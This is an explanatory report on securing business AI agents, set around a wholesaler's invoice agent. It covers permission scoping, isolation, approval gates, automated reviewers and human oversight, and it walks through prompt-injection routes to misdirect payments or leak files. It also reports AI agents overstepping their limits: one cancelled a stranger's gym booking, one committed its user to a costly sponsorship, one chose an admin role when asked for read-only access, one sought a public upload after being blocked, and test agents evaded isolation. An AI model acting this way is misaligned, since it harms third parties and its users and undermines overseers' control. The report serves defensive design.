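*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Its software maps what a skill does, generates requests that a user might make, and reruns the skill with suspicious actions removed. An action counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or the task succeeds without it. Nearly one in ten skills from public marketplaces (6,590 of 68,312) contained at least one such action. One skill meant to chart a user's working hours also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the user's command history. The software can make mistakes, but it agreed closely with human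 labels on a test set of 200 skills.

The connections between agents and tools are often poorly secured as well. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers that offered tools this way. About 30 per cent used OAuth, a system for granting a program limited access without giving it a password. Another 29 per cent relied on fixed tokens or keys, and many of the rest required no login. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers and found that 380 lacked OAuth. Across a larger group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that were listed as able to run operating system commands and required no credentials. These public servers probably include many hobby projects, so a business's private connections may well be more secure.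 But a deployer should check how a tool controls access before connecting an agent to it.

Companies often give an agent the same access as the employee whose work it does. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much unnecessary access this leaves, using 600 invented requests at a fictional company. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Compared with giving an agent all 15, limiting it to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4 per cent on 100 requests held back for testing. The measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so it overstates the benefit of strict systems. Even so, the gap suggests that giving an invoice agent a clerk's access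 leaves most of the unnecessary access in place.

### What isolation achieves

Isolation confines damage to the environment the agent runs in. *AgentBay* (2025) introduces an isolation system of the same name and reports tests of it. In those tests, destructive actions on an ordinary Linux machine made it permanently unstable and exposed its credentials, while the same actions in an isolated session damaged only that session's files.

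The slowdown seems manageable. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, a design that keeps third-party components apart, had an overhead of less than 30 per cent on most of the queries tested. Another design groups an agent's actions so that the system can reverse them. This worked every time in its designers' own tests, though a payment to a thief's bank is harder to reverse than a file deletion.

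The main limit of isolation for the wholesaler is that even a perfectly isolated agent can pay the wrong account if the company has given it a payment login. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, test agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through the cache of a shared software repository, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026). A deployer should therefore check what its isolated environments share, and should not store valuable credentials inside them.

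### Rebuilding the invoice agent

The wholesaler's original agent reads email, edits the supplier file and schedules payments, all with one set of logins. The rebuilt version divides the work:

- A model with no other access reads each invoice and fills in a form: supplier, order number, invoice number, amount and date.
- Ordinary software compares the form with the order and the delivery record. It can read those records but not change them.
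- If they match, the software asks the payment system to schedule the payment. The payment system pays only the account already in the supplier file, never more than the order allows, and never the same invoice number twice from the same supplier.
- If an email asks for new bank details, the model can put a proposal in a queue. It holds no credential that can change the supplier file, and neither does the matching software. A clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file and makes the change with their own login.

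The proposal form should have fixed fields and no space for the model's comments. Otherwise, an injection could make the agent add "already confirmed by phone", and a busy clerk might believe it.

The new design changes what an attacker can achieve through each path in the threat model.

| Path | What a successful injection can still do |
|---|---|
| False bank details, then a payment | Put a false proposal in front of a clerk |
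| Supplier file sent out by email or web | Nothing by this route, because the model can't open the file, send email or reach the web |
| False invoice and payment | Get a false invoice paid only if it matches a real order and delivery |
| Stored notes | Nothing on later invoices, because the model starts afresh each time |
| Compromised PDF plug-in | Corrupt the forms it helps to fill in, but not the supplier file or the payment rules |
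| Error log | Trigger another attempt, which the payment system refuses if the invoice number is the same |

The bank details path remains the most dangerous, but an attacker now has to deceive a person who is supposed to make a phone call, whereas one email was enough before the change. Even without an attack, if the model confuses two suppliers with similar names, the order number will usually expose the mistake before any money moves.

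The new design takes staff time. If each of the 40 monthly changes takes a clerk 15 minutes, that comes to ten hours a month. Some suppliers will wait longer for their money while the clerk tries to reach them. Strict matching will also reject honest invoices that have a mistyped order number or cover a part delivery. If that happened to 5 per cent of the 4,000 invoices, staff would have 200 to sort out each month, which could easily take longer than the phone calls. Someone also has to set up the separate logins, and an older accounting package may not offer one that can read supplier records but not edit them. In that case the wholesaler could give the agent a daily copy of the records it needs.

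### Whether tight limits make an agent useless

One objection is that companies buy agents to save work, and every limit gives some of that work back to people. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that restricting an agent can make it less useful. It adds that granting and removing permissions for each task works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, which are a large part of an agent's appeal.

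Noyan's results support the objection. At the settings used for the main comparison, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks. Noyan had set the threshold for business use in advance at fewer than 10 per cent. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead cut the rate to 11 per cent, but that model granted more unnecessary permissions. People who are repeatedly blocked may also approve very broad access just to finish their work.

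How practical these limits are depends heavily on the agent's job, however. Wu and colleagues added conditions so that the excess actions they had found in skills ran only when the task called for them. This cut the number of excess actions in their tests by 88.56 per cent, and every legitimate task they tested still worked. An invoice agent repeats a few known steps, so the wholesaler can set its permissions once. An assistant that fixes code in the morning and plans a conference in the afternoon is much harder to restrict in advance.

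For less predictable work, a company can follow the Five Eyes agencies' advice to start with narrow access, widen it as the agent proves reliable and narrow it again after failures. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more automatic version. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and could borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each loan would draw on a budget, and more powerful permissions and repeated requests would use up more of it. If the agent kept needing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner could make it permanent. The idea is promising but has not been tested.

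An agent's good track record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the wholesaler's agent processes 12,000 honest invoices in three months without an error. That would still be consistent with a true error rate of about 0.025 per cent, or one mistake a month. It would also be almost no evidence of how the agent responds to a hostile invoice, because the agent may never have seen one. People may still rely on this kind of evidence when deciding whether to grant access. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which participants tended to grant agents too much access and became less willing to grant it after an agent made mistakes. People could therefore keep granting permissions to an agent that makes few mistakes, even though it has become no harder to deceive.

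So before relaxing a limit, the wholesaler should ask what it guards against. If a limit exists because the agent might misread an invoice, three good months are a fair reason to relax it, for example by allowing small differences between an invoice and its order. They are not a reason to lift the ban on changing bank details, which exists because strangers can write to the agent and will still be able to.

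## Choosing which actions need human approval

The invoice system can still do harm after its access is cut back, because its job is to get suppliers paid. The deployer has to decide which of the agent's remaining actions need a person's approval. Requiring approval for every action would take a lot of staff time, and people who receive hundreds of requests tend to approve them without reading them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They leave operators to define the classes, and four are probably enough for most businesses.

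### Four classes of action

| Class | What happens | Which actions belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | The agent acts, and the system logs it as usual | Those that change nothing and send nothing outside |
| Run and report | The agent acts, and a named person hears about it in time to reverse it | Those that the company can fully reverse, that could cost little, and that affect no outsider |
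| Wait for one approval | The system holds the action until an authorised person approves it | Those that are hard to reverse, could be costly, or affect outsiders |
| Never delegate, or require two people | A person does it without the agent, or two people approve it | Those that could cause a severe loss, or that change the controls themselves |

Four questions place an action in a class.

1. Can the company reverse it? The answer has to include whatever happens before anyone notices. Restoring a supplier's old account number takes a minute, but it doesn't bring back money already paid to the new one.
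2. How large could the loss be? The deployer should estimate both the worst single action and the total that could build up before someone steps in.
3. Does it affect anyone outside the company, or commit the company to them?
4. Could untrusted text have influenced it? If so, and the action changes something, it moves up one class, unless ordinary software has checked the values against records that outsiders can't edit.

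At the wholesaler, a payment needs one approval because it is hard to reverse. It doesn't move to a stricter class, because software has already compared the invoice with the order and takes the account number from the supplier file. A change of bank details would also start in the approval class, since it could misdirect months of payments. But the new account number always comes from a message that a stranger could have written, and the wholesaler has no record to check it against. The change therefore moves to the strictest class, where the agent may only propose it.

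The software company Dayos offers an example of why the fourth question matters. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the updated version of Singapore's voluntary framework, describes how Dayos sorted its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 per cent, such as corrections to the chart of accounts, need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the last 10 per cent, which include changes to security and permissions.

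Most of this is sensible, but Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. Although the company can reset a password again, it can't undo what an impostor read while logged in, and a review two weeks later would come too late. The risk depends on who asked for the reset, which none of Dayos's three scores measures. Unless other software has already confirmed the requester's identity, a person should confirm it before the reset.

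Deployers should classify each action by its inputs as well as the tool it uses, because one tool can perform actions in several classes. An email tool might send a reminder to a colleague or the whole supplier file to a stranger. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The wholesaler could similarly hold any payment more than double a supplier's usual amount. The agent should not be able to take an action until someone has classified it.

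### The agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list

An Australian case from August 2026 showed that even a trivial task can need human approval. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, reports that a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving up. The agent tested the booking system, discovered that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. When he told the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't put the other person back.

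Accounts differ slightly on what Andrew asked for. Sharma reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to. In neither account did he give it permission to cancel a stranger's place. The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Cyber Security Centre's parent agency, commented that the user hadn't explicitly approved the action and the agent couldn't reverse it. The directorate recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve third-party services or other users.

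A company that sorted actions only by money would have allowed this one without approval, because a place in a gym class is worth very little. A test for hostile text would also have missed it, since there was none. The third question would have identified it because the action took something from an outsider. A test for reversibility would have too, but only if the deployer considered whose booking it was. Andrew could probably have rejoined the list if the agent had cancelled his own place, so a deployer assessing each tool in general might well have marked "cancel booking" as safe.

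The agent told Andrew exactly what it had done, but only after it had cancelled another customer's booking, when the report could no longer help that customer. Acting first and reporting afterwards works only for actions that someone can reverse. Requiring Andrew's approval would have helped only if the request had identified the booking as another customer's, which would have given him a reason to refuse. A request such as "Cancel booking to improve your position?" sounds harmless because it leaves that out.

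The gym's software was also partly at fault, since it apparently didn't check whether the booking belonged to the person cancelling it. A deployer can't rely on other companies' systems to block actions its agent should not take.

### Small payments, harmless emails and changes of permission

A thief can get around an approval threshold by keeping each payment below it. Suppose the wholesaler required approval only above $5,000, a limit like the one in the Coalition for Secure AI's sample rule. The agent handles about 200 invoices per working day, so nearly $1 million a day could go out in payments that nobody had approved. Even a thief who doesn't know the exact threshold can keep invoices small to attract less attention. The wholesaler therefore needs limits on running totals, per day and per receiving account. Totals per supplier name aren't enough, because a thief could use one account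 for several suppliers.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses a ceiling of this kind for its payroll agent, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the combined bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director makes one decision a month, and because the ceiling applies to the combined total, a thief can't get around it by splitting a payment into smaller ones. The ceiling doesn't ensure that each salary goes to the right person, so account details need a separate check.

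A manager reading the text of a payment notice would find nothing wrong, even if the web address of an image in it contained another supplier's bank details. The approval screen therefore has to list the recipients, attachments and full web addresses, and the system should refuse outright to send anything from the supplier file to an outsider. A fixed notice that ordinary software sends to the address on file needs no approval, because the agent wrote none of it.

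An agent can also change the destination while carrying out the same task. Anthropic describes an internal case in which its coding agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. An engineer who had approved "upload the report" an hour earlier would not have meant to allow a public upload.

An agent can cause harm by making promises in an email. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.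 Requiring approval only for payments would have been too late, because no money moved when the agent sent its message. An agent that writes to outsiders should need human approval before it accepts a price, a deadline or any other term.

Changes to an agent's own permissions belong in the strictest class because they alter what the agent can do next without asking. They look harmless under the four questions, since an administrator can reverse them, they cost nothing, and they affect no outsider. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked the coding agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A manager would readily have approved a request that said only "grant billing access", because the problem was visible only in the name of the role.

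The wholesaler should also look for actions that weaken a control indirectly, such as raising the payment limit, adding a company to the list of approved suppliers or editing the phone number used for confirmation calls. None of these is labelled as a permission change. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, lists less obvious examples among the actions that the automated check blocks by default, including approving the agent's own code changes, starting another agent that runs without approval or isolation, and sending keystrokes to the agent's own interface.

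### Building a gate that holds

An approval step can fail even when the company requires it for the right action. Five properties make it harder to bypass.

**The system that carries out the action should block it until a person approves.** An agent told to ask first may "forget" the instruction, as IMDA warns, even without hostile text to override it. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it, the automated check rereads that message each time, but the message may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a firm guarantee. At the wholesaler, the payment system itself should hold the payment, whichever agent, plug-in or script sent the request.

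The reviewer should see the actual values and where they came from. Ordinary software should copy these from the request and the company's records instead of relying on the agent's summary, because whatever misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. For a change of bank details, the approval screen should show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the address the request came from, and the phone number on file.

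IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and not to give people long logs or raw data. A short request can still show real values if someone chooses the five or six that matter. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds plain-language explanations to complicated commands. In one example, it explains that a command will back up a database without modifying it. This helps a user who can't read the command, but a wrong explanation could mislead the same user completely. The explanation should therefore never replace the command in the request.

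In Claude Code's automatic mode, approval covers only the specific action the user names. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) isn't enough. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one use. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for a session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. To compensate, CodeBuddy checks later commands and asks again if one looks suspicious. That seems reasonable for fetching documentation but would be a poor way to handle payments.

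**Any change voids the approval.** When a manager approves a request, the system can store a hash, a short code calculated from the request's contents. If someone later alters the amount or the account number, the hash no longer matches and the system refuses to act. The system should also check that the underlying records are the same, since a payment approved for "the account on file" could go to a different account if the file has changed. Approvals need an expiry date for a similar reason. Claude Code can refuse an action if another program alters it after the automated review.

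If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not go ahead. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable. Some office software instead approves a request if nobody objects within a day or two, so a thief could succeed by writing on the Friday before a holiday. Denying by default can also block requests from honest suppliers who write at that time, so the wholesaler should name a deputy for each approver and show the deputy the same screen.

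After a refusal, an agent may also look for another route, as happened with Anthropic's failed upload. The wholesaler should therefore test whether the agent can reach the same result through another tool. Requiring approval for payments offers very little protection if the agent can make them through a second login that doesn't require it.

### Confirming bank details by phone

The wholesaler could still pay a thief even if all five properties were in place. If an ordinary fraudster emails a new account number, the screen will accurately show that number and the mailbox it came from. The fraudster may even have broken into the real supplier's mailbox and sent the email from there. Even a careful manager could not tell from the request that it is false.

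That is why the clerk has to phone the supplier on the number already on file. Replying to the email or calling a number on the new invoice doesn't count. The clerk should make the call, because someone who phones in to confirm the change may be the thief. It is also safer to ask the supplier to read out the new account number than to read it to them and ask if it's right, since a busy person will often just say yes.

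Suppliers sometimes change their phone number and bank at the same time. A thief would claim the same thing, so the clerk shouldn't accept the new number from the message. The clerk could try another contact from the original contract, and a second employee should approve the result. The system should hold the supplier's payments until somebody confirms the change, because the old account may be closed and the new one may belong to a criminal.

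### What current products confirm, and what they leave to the deployer

The confirmation features in agent products mostly reflect what their developers expect the agent to do. Claude Code is built for programming, so its default list of blocked actions consists largely of operations on code and servers, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or changes to a live system. When a user starts a new session, it now usually begins in automatic mode, where an automated check replaces human approval.

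Companies can restore human approval with "ask" rules, which force a prompt, or block an action in every mode with "deny" rules. In Anthropic's settings, companies can also list the code repositories, storage and web domains that the automated check should trust. The "ask" and "deny" rules match a command as written, and according to the documentation, in one configuration the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't match. That's another reason to put the final check in the system that holds the money. Anthropic also says that automatic mode is not a replacement for review of sensitive operations.

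Unattended runs need separate planning. When a script starts Claude Code with no mode set, recent versions deny any action that needs approval unless the company has already written a rule allowing it or connected some way for a person to answer. This default is safe, but a hurried engineer may be tempted to write a very broad rule so that the overnight job will finish.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT agent for general tasks on the web, and its protections are broader and less exact. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says the agent will ask permission before "actions of consequence". At launch, the product blocked risky actions such as bank transfers and required a supervised "Watch Mode" for some tasks, including sending email, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. An OpenAI help page lists confirmations, refusals and supervision on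 certain sites, and says these measures don't remove all the risk. A company can't tell from the phrase "actions of consequence" whether accepting a supplier's new payment terms would trigger a request, so it would have to test that case and test it again after an update.

| Product | What it confirms or blocks | What the deployer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An automated check reviews most risky actions, and "ask" rules bring in a person | Write the rules, list trusted systems, and arrange approval for unattended runs |
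| ChatGPT agent | It asks before high-impact actions, refuses some, and requires supervision on certain sites | Find out which of the company's own actions trigger a request, and decide who may answer |
| CodeBuddy | It reads files freely but asks before edits, commands and network requests | Choose stricter settings for sensitive projects, and limit permanent approvals |

None of these features would show the wholesaler's clerk an instruction to pick up the phone. They also rely on the agent's user being the right person to approve what it does. In a company, that user may be a junior employee with no authority to spend money, and the product may have no record of this. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets standards for Australian government bodies, requires them to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions. A private company also has to choose who is accountable, and then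 set its payment system to accept approvals only from the people it has chosen.

### What approval costs the wholesaler

Suppose an hour of staff time costs the wholesaler $60. The table assumes 240 working days a year.

| What staff do | Time each | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call back on all 480 changes of bank details | 15 minutes | 120 | $7,200 |
| Approve one batch of payments each working day | 15 minutes | 60 | $3,600 |
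| Approve all 48,000 payments separately | 3 minutes | 2,400 | $144,000 |

Approving every payment would take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job, and would cost $144,000, 20 times the $7,200 cost of the calls. Most of that money would pay people to repeat comparisons that software has already made. The approvals would also do little to stop the most dangerous attack, because once a false account number is in the supplier file, every detail that a clerk could check in three minutes would match. The calls provide information that the wholesaler's records don't contain.

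Payments still need approval, but approving them in a daily batch takes less time. A manager can't examine 200 payments in 15 minutes, so the screen should show the total and highlight unusually large amounts, new suppliers, and the first payment to any account that has recently changed. For a changed account, it should also show who made the confirmation call and when, which gives the wholesaler a second chance to notice if nobody called. The approval applies only to that exact list, so the manager has to approve it again if anything changes.

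Together, the calls and the daily batch would cost $10,800 a year, or about 23 cents per invoice, compared with $3 per invoice for approving each payment. The estimates leave out the cost of delay. Some suppliers won't answer the phone for days, and a few will complain about late payment or withdraw a discount. The wholesaler can reduce these delays by telling suppliers that it confirms every change by phone, so that they give notice before they switch banks.

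## When human approval fails, and how to make it count

The manager who approves the wholesaler's daily batch of payments might spend fifteen minutes on it or five seconds, and the payment system records the same approval either way. The approval protects the company only if the manager would notice a bad payment and refuse it. In three recent experiments with ordinary approval prompts, people supervising agents approved 40 to 86 per cent of the requests they should have refused. The results depended heavily on what the prompt showed and how many prompts people had already answered.

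### How often people approve

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 per cent. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.99 per cent of them, and someone who approved everything unread would accept 100 per cent. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, so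 testing whether reviewers notice danger requires sending them dangerous requests.

### What happens when the request is dangerous

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

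The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. Engineers protecting their own code would probably do better, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the automated check.

People did better in two smaller studies with fewer requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. Most of them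 allowed a fairly harmless phone call to an airport, but about a third also let the agent read private messages.

Reviewing requests was easier in both studies than in a real job. Half the requests were bad in one study and more than a third in the other, and sessions lasted 20 minutes or less on average, so nobody had time to get used to seeing harmless requests for weeks.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they were about as confident on the tasks where they missed more. A better display may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. The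 wholesaler therefore can't rely on its clerk's own opinion of how well the clerk checks.

### Why reviewers miss bad requests

Some reviewers get too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent take every action without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

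Bad requests are also rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and a manager reviews each of the wholesaler's 48,000 annual payments. The manager will see about five fraudulent payments a year. At the 5 per cent refusal rate from the later part of Anthropic's sessions, the manager would stop about one fraudulent payment every four years. If the manager also wrongly held 1 per cent of good payments, staff would have to clear up about 480 false alarms a year.

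Suppose the same five thefts are instead attempted through false requests to change bank details. The clerk handles 480 such requests a year, so about one in a hundred is false. False requests are still rare, but the clerk sees far fewer genuine ones between them.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain the information that would reveal the problem. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see anything wrong.

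Automation bias is much older than AI agents. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Nanda Min Htin, describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned, although a safe route was clearly marked. People may trust an agent in the same way because they have chosen to give it the job. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the attack. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other participants because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

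Reviewers' skills also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation to AI agents. Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year may no longer recognize an unusual one.

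Finally, the person who approves an action usually wants the work finished. The software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) based how closely they watched an agent on the risk, but also on time pressure. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, which is a reason not to let a product turn a run of approvals into a standing permission.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

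**Sending fewer requests** is the best-supported way to avoid overloading reviewers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing, which lets an agent work freely within fixed limits on files and network access, cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have 16, well below the 50 after which the testers rarely refused. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine requests use up the attention reviewers need for dangerous ones, so a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five.

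Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked only 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered. The wholesaler gets the same certainty by giving the agent no login that can change bank details.

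**Better information** on the approval screen also helps. Hossain and colleagues tested four screens. Unsafe approvals fell from 55 per cent with the conventional prompt to 43 per cent when the screen showed the exact details of the action, and to 33 per cent when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth screen used the same facts but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Unsafe approvals fell to 24 per cent, although the difference from the third screen could be due to chance. People using the fourth screen also refused more legitimate requests (14 per cent, against 8 per cent with the conventional prompt) and took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. An extra 17 seconds on each of the wholesaler's 480 bank changes would add a little over two hours a year.

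**Seeded tests** are false requests that the company plants to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them and suggest giving a reviewer who misses one a break, different duties or retraining. Such tests can reveal weak review. When researchers planted errors in the output of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest, so a company that plants only obvious fakes will overestimate how well its reviewers perform.

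There is less evidence that seeding makes reviewers more careful, but it should help with the problem that bad requests are rare. If the wholesaler planted two false bank changes a month among the 40 real ones, the clerk would see a bad request every couple of weeks instead of every ten weeks. A few suppliers would have to agree to take part, so that when the clerk phoned to check, someone could truthfully say they hadn't changed banks. The database would also have to reject the planted changes even if the clerk approved them. If the clerk caught all 24 fakes in a year, the true miss rate could still be up to about 12 per cent.

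**Refusal rates and reading times** are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer for complicated requests. They also acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that people adapt to whatever is measured. A clerk who knows about a 30-second minimum can leave the screen open and do something else. At the wholesaler, phone records would be a better measure. If the system shows 40 confirmed changes in a month but the phone log shows only 25 calls to suppliers, somebody has been skipping calls.

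**Rotation and breaks** have only indirect support. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands caught fell from 17 to 5 per cent, which suggests that long sessions make review worse, but even rested testers missed five in six. Rotation would do little for a clerk who handles two bank changes a day, but would make more sense for someone who reviews an agent's requests all afternoon.

**A second reviewer** helps less when both people read the same screen, because they tend to miss the same things. If each missed a quarter of bad requests and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in sixteen. Anthropic's test offers rough evidence on whether mistakes overlap, because its testers and its automated check judged the same commands. Of the 116 commands the automated check missed, the testers caught six, or 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent overall. A second reviewer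 is more useful with a different source of information, for example if a clerk phones the supplier while a manager looks at the payment. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the action going ahead, which would rule out a buyer approving payments to a favourite supplier.

### When an automated reviewer is the more careful choice

Auto-review is OpenAI's version of Anthropic's automated check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent. Isolation made review unnecessary for 9,280 of them. Without Auto-review, people would have been asked to approve the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask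 a person.

Published error rates vary enormously.

| Reviewer and test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's check, on real actions by its staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic's check, on the commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| OpenAI's Auto-review, on invented overeager actions and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on deliberately vague tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 54%, 93% and 80% | 37%, 10% and 31% |
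| The same three, with the permitted scope stated | 8%, 20–26% and 20% | 2%, 3% and 2% |

The figures in the first three rows come from the developers' measurements of their own products. The 17 per cent figure is based on so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

The last two rows come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an independent test whose tasks deliberately left out important limits. In one, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's, and the reviewer allowed it. When the researchers added a sentence limiting the job to the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same action. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request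 or in what the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help, because they had no access to the rule either.

That explains much of the gap between the rows. The testers' commands were obviously dangerous, while most of Yang and colleagues' were wrong only because of something the user hadn't written down. So a company that wants an automated reviewer should start by writing down what the agent may touch. It should expect worse results than those in the last row, because the researchers took their added sentences from the benchmark's own answers, and a real company's rules will have gaps.

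For a software team whose agent makes hundreds of technical requests a day, using an automated reviewer with written rules, in addition to isolation, is probably more careful than relying on a person. In practice, that person is likely to be an engineer who approves 97 per cent of prompts or has switched them off. Data from real use also support this, though less firmly. Among Claude Code sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

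The same swap would be a mistake for the wholesaler's bank details, because no automated reviewer can replace the phone call to the supplier. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused.

### Whether having a person in the loop is enough

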